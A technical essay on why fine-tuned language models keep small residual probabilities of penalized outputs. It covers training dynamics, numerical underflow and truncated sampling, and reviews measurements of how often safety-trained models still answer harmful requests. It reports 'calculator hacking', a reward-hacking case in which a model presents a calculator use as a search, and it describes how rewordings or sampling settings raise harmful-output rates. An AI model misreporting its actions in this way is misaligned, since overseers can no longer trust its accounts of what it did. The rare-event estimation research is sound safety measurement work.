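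When a policy has many outputs, training can therefore converge exponentially and still correct the probabilities of the rarest outputs very slowly. The average reward can be almost perfect long before those probabilities are accurate.

### Natural gradient and early stopping

The natural policy gradient removes the slowdown by measuring the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than its logits. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by an inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. When every output has its own free logit, this cancels the factor $\pi(a)$. Each step then adds $\eta\,r(a)$ to the logit of $a$, up to a constant shared by all outputs, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a rare output's logit falls as fast as that of a common output with the same reward.

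In terms of probabilities, one step is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)=\frac{\pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b\pi_k(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}}.$$

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that this is the exact maximizer of $\eta$ times the average reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy. In other words, each step solves the KL-regularized problem with coefficient $1/\eta$, using the current policy as the reference. After a total training time of $t$, the steps combine into

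$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta=1/t$, although the objective has no KL term. Stopping early has the same effect as choosing a larger coefficient. In the parcel example with $P=1$, natural gradient training until $t=10$ gives exactly the policy that is optimal for $\beta=0.1$.

| Training time | Ordinary gradient (approximate) | Natural gradient | Equivalent $\beta$ for natural gradient |
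|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0037 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.0050 | $1.9\times10^{-24}$ | 0.02 |

The result also holds when the policy chooses one token at a time, provided the steps are small. Natural gradient changes a token's log probability at a rate equal to its advantage, which is the average reward after choosing the token minus the average reward before choosing it. Over a whole reply, these differences add up to the reply's reward minus the policy's average reward, because the intermediate averages cancel. The reply's probability therefore follows the same exponential formula. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the inverse Fisher matrix also cancels the dependence on how often the policy reaches each point, so a rare phrase such as "what the" no longer slows training.

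Natural gradient still does not reduce any probability to exactly zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) observes that every finite-size step preserves the policy's support. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on the remaining shortfall. This bound decreases exponentially with the number of steps but stays positive after any finite number of them.

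With a KL term in the objective, natural gradient and the ordinary gradient have the same optimum in the parcel example, but natural gradient approaches it much faster. The model's probability of swearing comes within a factor of two of its optimal value, $4.6\times10^{-7}$, after a training time of about 27 with natural gradient and 4.1 million with the ordinary gradient.

Early stopping also matters in training runs without a KL term, because the starting model still influences the result after finitely many steps. But the equation $\beta=1/t$ is exact only for natural gradient with free logits. An exact natural gradient step is impractical for a network with billions of weights, because the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for each weight. The length of an ordinary training run therefore can't be converted into an equivalent $\beta$.

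The optimizer adds another complication. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured entropy changes and those predicted by logit-update theory. The paper suggests that the theory fails because it assumes plain gradient steps, while the training runs used another optimizer. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a single weight controlled only the swear word's logit, Adam would undo much of the gradient's fading by rescaling a small but steady gradient into a step of normal size. But in a language model, the same weights affect many tokens, and the more common tokens largely determine the scaling.

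PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once a token with a negative advantage has lost a set fraction of its earlier probability, often 20 percent, lowering it further does not improve the training objective until the program draws a new batch. At 20 percent per batch, a token would need about 45 batches that contain it to fall from 0.01 to $4.6\times10^{-7}$. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on decreases makes the policy more random and the limit on increases makes it less random, so clipping can shift the residual probability in either direction.

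### Outputs that training never samples

The gradients so far are exact averages over all outputs. Real training estimates them from rollouts, which are outputs that the policy generates during training. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the effect of a single sampled token $y$ with advantage $A$ on the logit of any token $v$:

$$z_v\leftarrow z_v+\eta A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-\pi(v)\big).$$

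When the policy samples a swear word, that word's logit falls by nearly $\eta|A|$, even if the word is rare. The average push on a rare word is small because the policy seldom samples it. When the policy samples some other token, the swear word's logit changes only in proportion to its own probability. It falls if the sampled token was better than average and rises if it was worse.

An output with a probability of $10^{-7}$ has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a million rollouts. Even at the parcel optimum of $4.6\times10^{-7}$, a million replies to the message have about a 63 percent chance of containing no swear word. A training run with fewer rollouts per prompt is unlikely to produce any direct evidence about such an output.

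In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the advantage was a reply's reward minus the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. In the simplified parcel example, the penalty has no effect until a sampled reply contains a swear word. If every sampled reply is clean, all have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

With more varied rewards, an unsampled output can still become less likely without any noticeable change in its own logit. If training raises the logits of good replies by 5, and another reply's logit stays the same, that reply's odds relative to the good ones fall by a factor of about 148. This reduction depends on the quality of the other replies, not on the size of the penalty.

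Generalization can have a stronger effect. Penalizing swear words in answers to other customers may also make the network less likely to use them in its reply to the parcel message. But rewarding the assistant for quoting customers accurately may make it more likely to repeat their swear words.

The KL term also depends on rollouts, so it may fail to raise the probability of an output that has become too rare. Suppose generalization reduces the probability of swearing to $10^{-10}$. The KL term then adds $\beta\log(0.01/10^{-10})$, or about 1.84, to the reward of a swearing reply, which more than offsets the penalty of 1. With the exact gradient, training would slowly make swearing more likely again. But the program would have to generate about ten billion replies, on average, to produce one that received this bonus.

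Training can thus leave a penalized output more or less likely than the formula predicts. The output may end up more likely because the gradient weakens before the policy reaches the optimum, or less likely because training on other outputs lowers its probability too far.

Random sampling is unlikely to make an action's probability fall very fast, at least in a simple case. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a policy with a free logit for each action, all starting at zero, and rewards between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of at most ½, the chance that a given logit ever falls below $-\log(n/\delta)$ during $n$ rounds is at most $\delta$. For a million rounds and $\delta=0.01$, this limit is about $-18.4$. If there are only two actions, their logits add to zero, so there is at least a 99 percent chance that the given action's probability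 stays above about $10^{-16}$.

The proof tracks the average of $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the action's logit. Lowering the logit makes $e^{-z}$ larger, but it also makes the action rarer and further drops in the logit smaller. These effects nearly cancel, so the average can grow by only a limited amount in each round. The guarantee does not directly apply to a language model, because its logits share weights.

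### Zeros from computer arithmetic

Softmax probabilities are always positive in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$, about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, and any positive value less than half of that rounds to zero.

Programs usually subtract the largest logit from every logit before applying the exponential, to avoid numbers too large to store. If a token's logit is more than about 104 below the largest, the computer then rounds its exponential to zero (underflow). Some hardware also rounds the very smallest numbers to zero, which lowers the threshold to a gap of about 87. In the 16-bit format with five exponent bits, the threshold is only about 17.

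With two outputs and $P=1$, ordinary gradient training would need a time of about $7\times10^{44}$ to create a logit gap of 104, while natural gradient would need about 99, starting from the parcel assistant's 1 percent. Once the computed probability is zero, the computed push on the logit is also zero, so further training cannot correct it directly. A program that works with log probabilities avoids this problem, because $-104$ is an ordinary number in 32-bit arithmetic. The same network can thus give a token a finite log probability in one program and zero probability in another.

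Limited precision in random draws can also remove rare tokens at much smaller gaps. The Gumbel-max trick samples a token by drawing a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each token, computing $g=-\log(-\log u)$, and selecting the token with the largest $\log\pi+g$. In exact arithmetic, this selects each token with its correct probability, and a very rare token wins when its $g$ is large enough. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) shows that 32-bit arithmetic limits $g$ to about 16.64, because the largest number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$.

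The paper derives how this cap changes the probabilities. For the least likely token, with probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the formula reduces to

$$p'=p\,\exp\!\big(-(1/p-V)\,2^{-24}\big).$$

For a two-token vocabulary, it gives these values.

| Probability under the model | Probability of drawing the token |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | $9.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
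| $10^{-8}$ | $2.6\times10^{-11}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1.3\times10^{-35}$ |

The formula doesn't account for the gaps between the random numbers that a 32-bit format can represent, but it shows how abruptly the tail disappears. A token at the parcel optimum of $4.6\times10^{-7}$ would lose about an eighth of its probability, while a token a hundred times rarer would almost never appear.

*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* studied models that fill in masked tokens over many small steps, where the bias accumulates. In samples generated with 2,048 steps, a measure of token variety was 5.17 with 32-bit draws and 5.66 with 64-bit draws. Imposing the same cap on the 64-bit draws lowered it to 5.12, which is evidence that the cap caused the difference. Ordinary token-by-token generation showed no notable problem at 32 bits, which is reassuring about the general quality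 of the text. However, such measures would hardly register losses among very rare tokens. In the table, a one-in-a-million token loses only about 6 percent of its probability and more common tokens lose even less, while rarer tokens lose much more.

These accidental zeros are not a reliable way to prevent swearing, because they depend on the software and hardware, and the network's logits are still finite. Zhang notes that text-generation programs can produce different probabilities from the training program even with identical weights, because they use different numerical routines and precision. Changing the sampling settings can also turn a zero into a positive probability. A temperature of 2 halves every logit gap, so a gap of 104 becomes 52 and the exponential is about $2.6\times10^{-23}$, which a 32-bit number can easily represent.

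Underflow also depends on the prompt. A swear word's probability may underflow in reply to the parcel message, yet the same word may be the most likely next token when a customer asks the assistant to repeat an angry complaint. Rounding applies equally to prohibited and permitted tokens, so it removes a rare surname as readily as an insult.

Finally, the prohibition applies to whole replies, but rounding acts on one token at a time, so a prohibited reply can be extremely unlikely without being rounded to zero. A swear word made of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 given the tokens before it, has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at that point in the reply. But a probability of 0.001 is too large to underflow or to be noticeably reduced by rounding in the random draw.

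## Measured probabilities of unwanted outputs in fine-tuned models

The formula gives the residual probability of a penalized output at the optimum, but real training can end with a probability well above or below that value. Only measurement can show how often a fine-tuned model produces an output its developers tried to suppress. Many safety tests use greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), which doesn't show the other answers the model could produce.

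### Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy decoding with repeated random sampling. On harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, all three open models they tested had higher average toxicity under sampling. They also tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but random sampling still produced correct answers.

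Their method puts an upper limit on the probability of an unwanted output. If none of $n$ sampled answers contains the output, the limit at 95 percent confidence is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. After 1,024 answers without the output, the number they sampled per question in some experiments, the limit is 0.29 percent. The limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero, so sampling alone cannot establish that an output is impossible. In the parcel example with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a developer would need about 6.5 million answers without the output to bring the limit down to the optimal policy's probability of $4.6\times10^{-7}$.

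Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew about ten times as many answers per request. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They sent each request 10,000 times, without adversarial prompting (jailbreaks), to five open models with safety training. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. Another language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

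| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request under greedy decoding and to 56 requests under repeated sampling. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples each.

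The percentages are the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws. A probability of only about 0.00007 per draw gives a request an even chance of doing so, which means Llama-3.1-8B could refuse a request almost every time and still count as having answered it. The test mostly misses rarer failures. At the parcel optimum, for example, 10,000 replies would have less than a 0.5% chance of containing a swear word.

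Judge errors accumulate when each request is sampled many times. Suppose a model never gave a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000. With 10,000 samples per request, about 63 percent of requests would still appear to have produced at least one harmful answer.

If the judge wrongly flagged every model's answers equally often, false alarms could account for at most roughly 17.9 percent of requests, the figure for Olmo, which would leave most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0 percent unexplained. But the judge may misread one model's style of answer more often than another's, and some cases are borderline. For example, one Llama answer that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake ID is illegal, then offered general steps for making one.

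Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judges make mistakes and that the study covers only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. The models are small (1 to 14 billion parameters), and none was trained exactly to the KL-regularized optimum. The experiment is good evidence that safety training often leaves a small positive probability of a harmful answer, but it does not test the formula's prediction of how small that probability should be.

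### Outputs too rare to sample

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate smaller probabilities. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then sampled from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This weighting corrects for the alteration, so the estimate is right on average. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

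The parcel assistant example shows how many fewer replies could be needed in an ideal case. With $\beta=0.1$, adding a bonus of 1.46 for swearing would raise its probability from $4.6\times10^{-7}$ under the optimal policy to about one half. Sampling a thousand replies from this altered policy and weighting each one that swears by about $9.2\times10^{-7}$ would give the original probability to within about 3 percent. Sampling the original policy directly would take about two billion replies to reach the same precision.

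Wu and Hilton (2024) used this kind of exponential reweighting to find rare inputs in an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often a random input would make a particular token the most probable one, using models that always output the most probable token, so the only randomness was in the input. One of their methods multiplies each input's probability by the exponential of the target token's logit divided by a temperature. They point out that the resulting distribution maximizes an average score minus a weighted KL divergence. The same reweighting that lowers the probability of penalized outputs can therefore be used to sample rare events often enough to study them.

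Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. Importance sampling generally gave better estimates than methods that extrapolate from the model's activations or logits, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

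Importance sampling can still return zero if the search finds no example of the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report this failure for the rarest tokens in the same setting. They also find that the best of the earlier activation-based methods tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Their alternative splits a rare event into a sequence of more common steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities. It was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates counted much more. Their experiments also used small transformers.

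Angell and colleagues report an estimated probability of zero that Qwen2.5-7B gives a harmful answer when asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The model uses a softmax, which gives every output a nonzero probability, so the zero is a result of sampling. When another language model reworded the request, the estimate rose to 14 percent.

Other rewordings had similarly large effects, although they kept roughly the same meaning and contained no deliberate attack. For each request, the researchers generated 25 versions and looked for the one most likely to produce a harmful answer. On the gender request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from $5.0\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. The lower figure is too small to check directly, since it would take hundreds of billions of answers to expect one that was harmful. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern at higher probabilities.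 In a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, replacing the original requests with their most harmful rewordings raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When a small probability matters

If each of $n$ independent answers breaks a rule with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the expected number of violations is $n\varepsilon$, and the chance of at least one, given earlier as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, is close to $1-e^{-n\varepsilon}$. A small probability therefore matters once it is around $1/n$ or larger. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use.

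For a billion copies of the parcel message, with $\beta=0.1$, the penalties considered earlier give these results.

| Penalty $P$ | Residual probability | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.6\times10^{-7}$ | 460 | Nearly 100% |
| 2.3 | $1.0\times10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | $1.9\times10^{-24}$ | $1.9\times10^{-15}$ | Effectively zero |

The severity of a violation determines how small $n\varepsilon$ needs to be. A shop could probably tolerate 460 swear words in a billion replies, but if the violations were usable instructions for a weapon, even one might be too many.

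Real messages also differ in how likely they are to cause a violation, and a few risky ones can produce most of the total. Suppose one message in a million is the request to repeat an angry complaint, which still leads to swearing 98 percent of the time with $P=1$. A billion messages would include a thousand of these requests, which would produce about 980 violations, roughly twice as many as all the ordinary messages together.

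### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who tests a thousand prompts may miss the ones that cause most of the problems after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be. For each test prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a prompt that produces the behaviour once in a thousand attempts from one that produces it once in a billion, even though a single answer to either would almost certainly look safe.

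They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern under fairly general conditions. If $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b.$$

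The method fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has one of one in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 0.2 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that testers would almost certainly miss with one answer per prompt could become fairly likely on some prompt after release.

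Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For most experiments they computed the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Across their experiments, the simulated deployments were up to three orders of magnitude larger than the tests.

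For the fixed sentences, 72 percent of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, the share was 86 percent. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

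The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt receives one answer. Because prompts have different probabilities $p_i$, this chance is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The probability of at least one unwanted output across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. With tests of 1,000 prompts, the average forecasting error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

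A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly instead of using a fixed sentence, and checked each answer for a relevant keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether at least one prompt would have a probability above 50 percent of producing an answer with the keyword.

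All these forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries adapt to a model and users find new applications for it, so actual deployments can be riskier than forecast. The largest simulated deployments were also far smaller than a service that handles billions of queries a day.

### Rates in larger models

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured unwanted behaviour in the GPT-5 series using about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers replaced the last answer in earlier ChatGPT conversations with one from the model they planned to release, and an automated grader checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked answers from real use to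 test whether the predicted rates were accurate.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

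At the higher rate, a billion similar answers would contain about 352,000 cases, so some unwanted behaviour in large models is far too common to call negligible. But this rate is an average over many kinds of conversation, so it isn't the probability for any one prompt. Calculator hacking may be common in a few situations and absent from most others.

The method cannot measure probabilities as low as those the formula predicts for large penalties. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

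In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use rare-event estimation to measure how often artificially generated prompts cause very long answers in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the open models, they also estimate how often such prompts cause heavy repetition. They use greedy decoding, so the randomness comes from the choice of prompt, not from sampling the answer. Their results show that rare-event estimation can work on leading models without access to the weights, but they do not measure the residual probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

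### Whether the KL term causes the failures

A critic can accept these measurements and still deny that the KL term has much to do with them. When $P/\beta$ is large, the theoretical residual probability is negligible. If the ratio is 50 and the reference model complies with a harmful request 999,999 times in a million, the optimal policy complies with probability $2\times10^{-16}$. With a ratio that large, the failures that researchers observe must have other causes. The reward network may have scored some harmful answers too highly, training may have stopped far from the optimum, or the model may not have generalized its refusals to new requests.

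Several of the measurements support the critic. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 16.6 percent of requests under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. A model at the optimum should not do this if the penalty is large.

Rewording effects also suggest uneven generalization. When Qwen2.5-7B was given a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the most harmful rewording, which multiplied the odds by about 4,100. Under the formula, a uniform penalty would produce this change only if the reference model's odds differed by the same factor. If the reference model complied equally often with both versions, the effective value of $P/\beta$ was about 8.3 lower for the rewording. This evidence is only suggestive because Angell and colleagues did not measure the reference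 model and deliberately picked the worst of 25 rewordings.

Calculator hacking is probably an example of imperfect rewards. Williams and colleagues describe it as reward hacking, behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer intended. If training rewarded it, then under the formula it would become more common, as with the parcel assistant's funny swearing replies, and removing the KL term would make the problem worse.

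But the critic's argument works only if $P/\beta$ was large. If a request has a harmful-answer probability of 0.00007, there is an even chance of at least one such answer in 10,000 draws. For the optimal policy to have this probability when $P/\beta$ is 50, the reference model would have to refuse less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts. When $P/\beta$ is 10, the reference model would have to comply only about 60 percent of the time, which is plausible for a model without safety training but less so for one that has already learned to refuse.

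Ratios of reward difference to KL coefficient near 10 are also realistic. Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.03 to 0.15, which give ratios of about 33 to 7 when the rewards for refusing and complying differ by 1. The formula could therefore account for some of the observed failures in a model trained at a ratio near 7, but at a ratio near 33 it predicts a negligible failure rate unless the reference model almost always complied.

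The published measurements are not enough to determine which explanation is right for a given model, because they do not include the reference probability $p_0$, the effective penalty $P$ and the coefficient $\beta$ together. Without all three values, almost any measured probability fits the formula for some choice of $p_0$ and $P/\beta$.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same $\beta$ and different penalties, then use importance sampling to estimate how often each copy gives the same harmful answers. At the optimum, the log odds of such an answer would fall by $1/\beta$ for each unit added to the penalty. If the reward network scored harmful answers too highly by a constant amount, the log odds would be higher by the same amount at every penalty but would still fall at this rate. If the odds stopped falling as the penalty grew, the more likely causes would be incomplete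 training, poor generalization or a penalty that missed some of the harmful answers.

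## How truncated sampling changes the result

A softmax network gives every swear word a positive probability, but the program that samples text from it can reduce that probability to exactly zero. Such programs commonly discard the less probable tokens at each step, so even a penalty much too small to make a word's probability negligible under the model can cause the word to be discarded. The program gives the word zero probability only in some contexts and with some sampling settings.

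### The model's distribution and the sampler's

At each step the network supplies a distribution $\pi(a\mid s)$ over the next token $a$, where $s$ is the text so far. The sampler is the part of the program that picks the token, and it may draw from a different distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the general form. The sampler chooses a set $S$ of tokens to keep, gives all others zero probability, and rescales the rest:

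$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in S}\pi(b\mid s)} & \text{if } a\in S,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The common methods differ only in how they choose $S$.

| Method | Tokens in $S$ |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The most probable token |
| Top-$k$ | The $k$ most probable tokens |
| Top-$p$, or nucleus sampling | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ |
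| Min-$p$ | Every token whose probability is at least $p_{\text{base}}$ times that of the most probable token |

Greedy decoding is top-$k$ with $k=1$. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) introduces min-$p$ and recommends a $p_{\text{base}}$ between 0.05 and 0.1.

Min-$p$ keeps a token if its logit is within $\log(1/p_{\text{base}})$ of the largest, which is a gap of 3.0 when $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability underflows to zero only when the gap reaches about 104. Truncation therefore gives zero probability to some tokens that the model would otherwise choose fairly often.

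### A finite penalty that leads to an exact zero

Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens. One is a swear word, with probability 0.2 under the reference model, and the other always leads to a clean reply. With $\beta=0.1$ and a penalty $P$ on swearing, the odds of the swear word under the optimal policy are $0.25\,e^{-10P}$, which is positive for every finite $P$.

A top-$p$ sampler with $p=0.95$ discards the swear word as soon as the permitted token reaches 0.95 by itself. The odds of swearing are then 1 to 19, so the condition is

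$$0.25\,e^{-10P}\le\frac{1}{19},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P\ge 0.1\log 4.75\approx 0.156.$$

At a penalty of 0.156, the model still gives swearing a probability of one in twenty, but the program never swears because truncation removes that option before sampling. Without truncation, the program would swear one time in twenty, and reducing the probability to one in a billion would take a penalty of about 1.93.

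For two tokens in general, where $p_0$ is the reference probability of the prohibited one, the smallest sufficient penalty under top-$p$ is

$$P=\beta\log\frac{p_0\,p}{(1-p_0)(1-p)}.$$

Under min-$p$, the penalty has to exceed $\beta\log\big(p_0/((1-p_0)\,p_{\text{base}})\big)$. With $p_0=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the sampler's settings determine the result as follows.

| Sampler | Penalty needed for an exact zero |
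|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None |
| Top-$p$, $p=0.9$ | 0.081 |
| Top-$p$, $p=0.95$ | 0.156 |
| Min-$p$, $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$ | 0.161 |
| Top-$p$, $p=0.99$ | 0.321 |
| Top-$k$, $k=50$ | No finite penalty is enough |

Greedy decoding would avoid the swear word even without the penalty, because it was already the less likely of the two tokens. Top-$k$ sampling with $k=50$ keeps both tokens whatever their probabilities, since there are only two. With a full vocabulary, it would discard the swear word if at least fifty other tokens were more probable.

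The same settings can also work against the developer by making swearing more likely. If the reference model begins its reply to a different message with the swear word 99 percent of the time, a penalty of 0.156 lowers that to about 95.4 percent. Because the swear word's probability still exceeds 0.95, the top-$p$ sampler discards the permitted token and the assistant swears every time. For the customer who wants an angry message repeated, a penalty of 1 left the probability of swearing at 98 percent. If that choice is made at a single token, top-$p$ at 0.95 raises it to 100 percent.

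### One rule in two contexts

An unlikely swear word can remain after truncation, because whether it is removed depends on the other tokens that could appear at the same point. Suppose that in one context the model gives a permitted token a probability of 0.97, a swear word 0.02 and another permitted token 0.01. In a second context, the same three tokens have probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

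In the first context, the leading token's probability reaches 0.95, so top-$p$ discards the other two tokens. In the second, the leading token has a probability of only 0.94, so the sampler adds the swear word, which brings the total to 0.99, and stops. Rescaling then raises the swear word's probability from 0.05 to $0.05/0.99$, or about 0.0505.

Min-$p$ with $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$ happens to give the same results. Its cutoff is 0.0485 in the first context, which removes the swear word, and 0.047 in the second, which keeps it. Top-$k$ with $k=50$ keeps all three tokens in both contexts.

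| Sampler | Probability of the swear word, first context | Probability of the swear word, second context |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Top-$p$, $p=0.95$ | 0 | 0.0505 |
| Min-$p$, $p_{\text{base}}=0.05$ | 0 | 0.0505 |
| Top-$k$, $k=50$ | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A drop in the leading token's probability from 0.97 to 0.94 can raise the rate at which a penalized token is sampled from zero to one time in twenty. There is also no fixed probability below which a token is always removed. Under min-$p$ at 0.05, a swear word with probability 0.02 survives whenever the leading token has a probability of 0.4 or less. The cutoff varies even more under top-$p$. Hewitt and colleagues report that after the single word "The", top-$p$ with GPT-2 allows more than ten thousand next words. The least likely of these must have a probability below one in ten thousand, so top-$p$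 can keep a token that rare in one context and discard one with a probability of 0.02 in another.

Raising the temperature can also bring a discarded token back. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities in the first context to about 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. If the program applies the temperature before it truncates, as in the implementation that Nguyen and colleagues describe, both top-$p$ and min-$p$ now keep all three tokens, and the swear word, which never appeared before, appears 12 percent of the time. Whoever controls the sampling settings, including anyone who downloads an open model, can therefore determine whether the swear word has zero probability without changing the model's weights.

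### From tokens to whole replies

Truncation, like rounding, acts on single tokens, while the prohibition covers whole replies. If $m_t$ is the total probability of the tokens kept at step $t$, the sampler gives a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens the probability

$$\tilde\pi(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{m_t},$$

provided that every one of its tokens survives at its own step. If the sampler cuts even one of them, the reply's probability is zero.

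Top-$p$ sampling can remove a reply that is far more probable than one it keeps. Suppose $p$ is 0.95 and a reply includes one token with a probability of 0.02, in a context where the leading token has 0.97, while every other token in the reply is certain. Sampling without truncation would produce this reply about once in fifty attempts, but top-$p$ makes it impossible because the leading token alone exceeds the threshold and all others are discarded. A reply of 100 tokens in which ten tokens are equally likely at every step has a probability of only $10^{-100}$, yet it remains possible. Nine of the ten tokens add up to only 0.9, so top-$p$ keeps all ten at each step.

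Replies that survive truncation also become more likely than under the original model. Each factor $1/m_t$ can be as large as $1/0.95$ under this setting, so a 100-token reply can become up to 169 times as likely. Truncation therefore gives some prohibited replies zero probability and can make others more likely.

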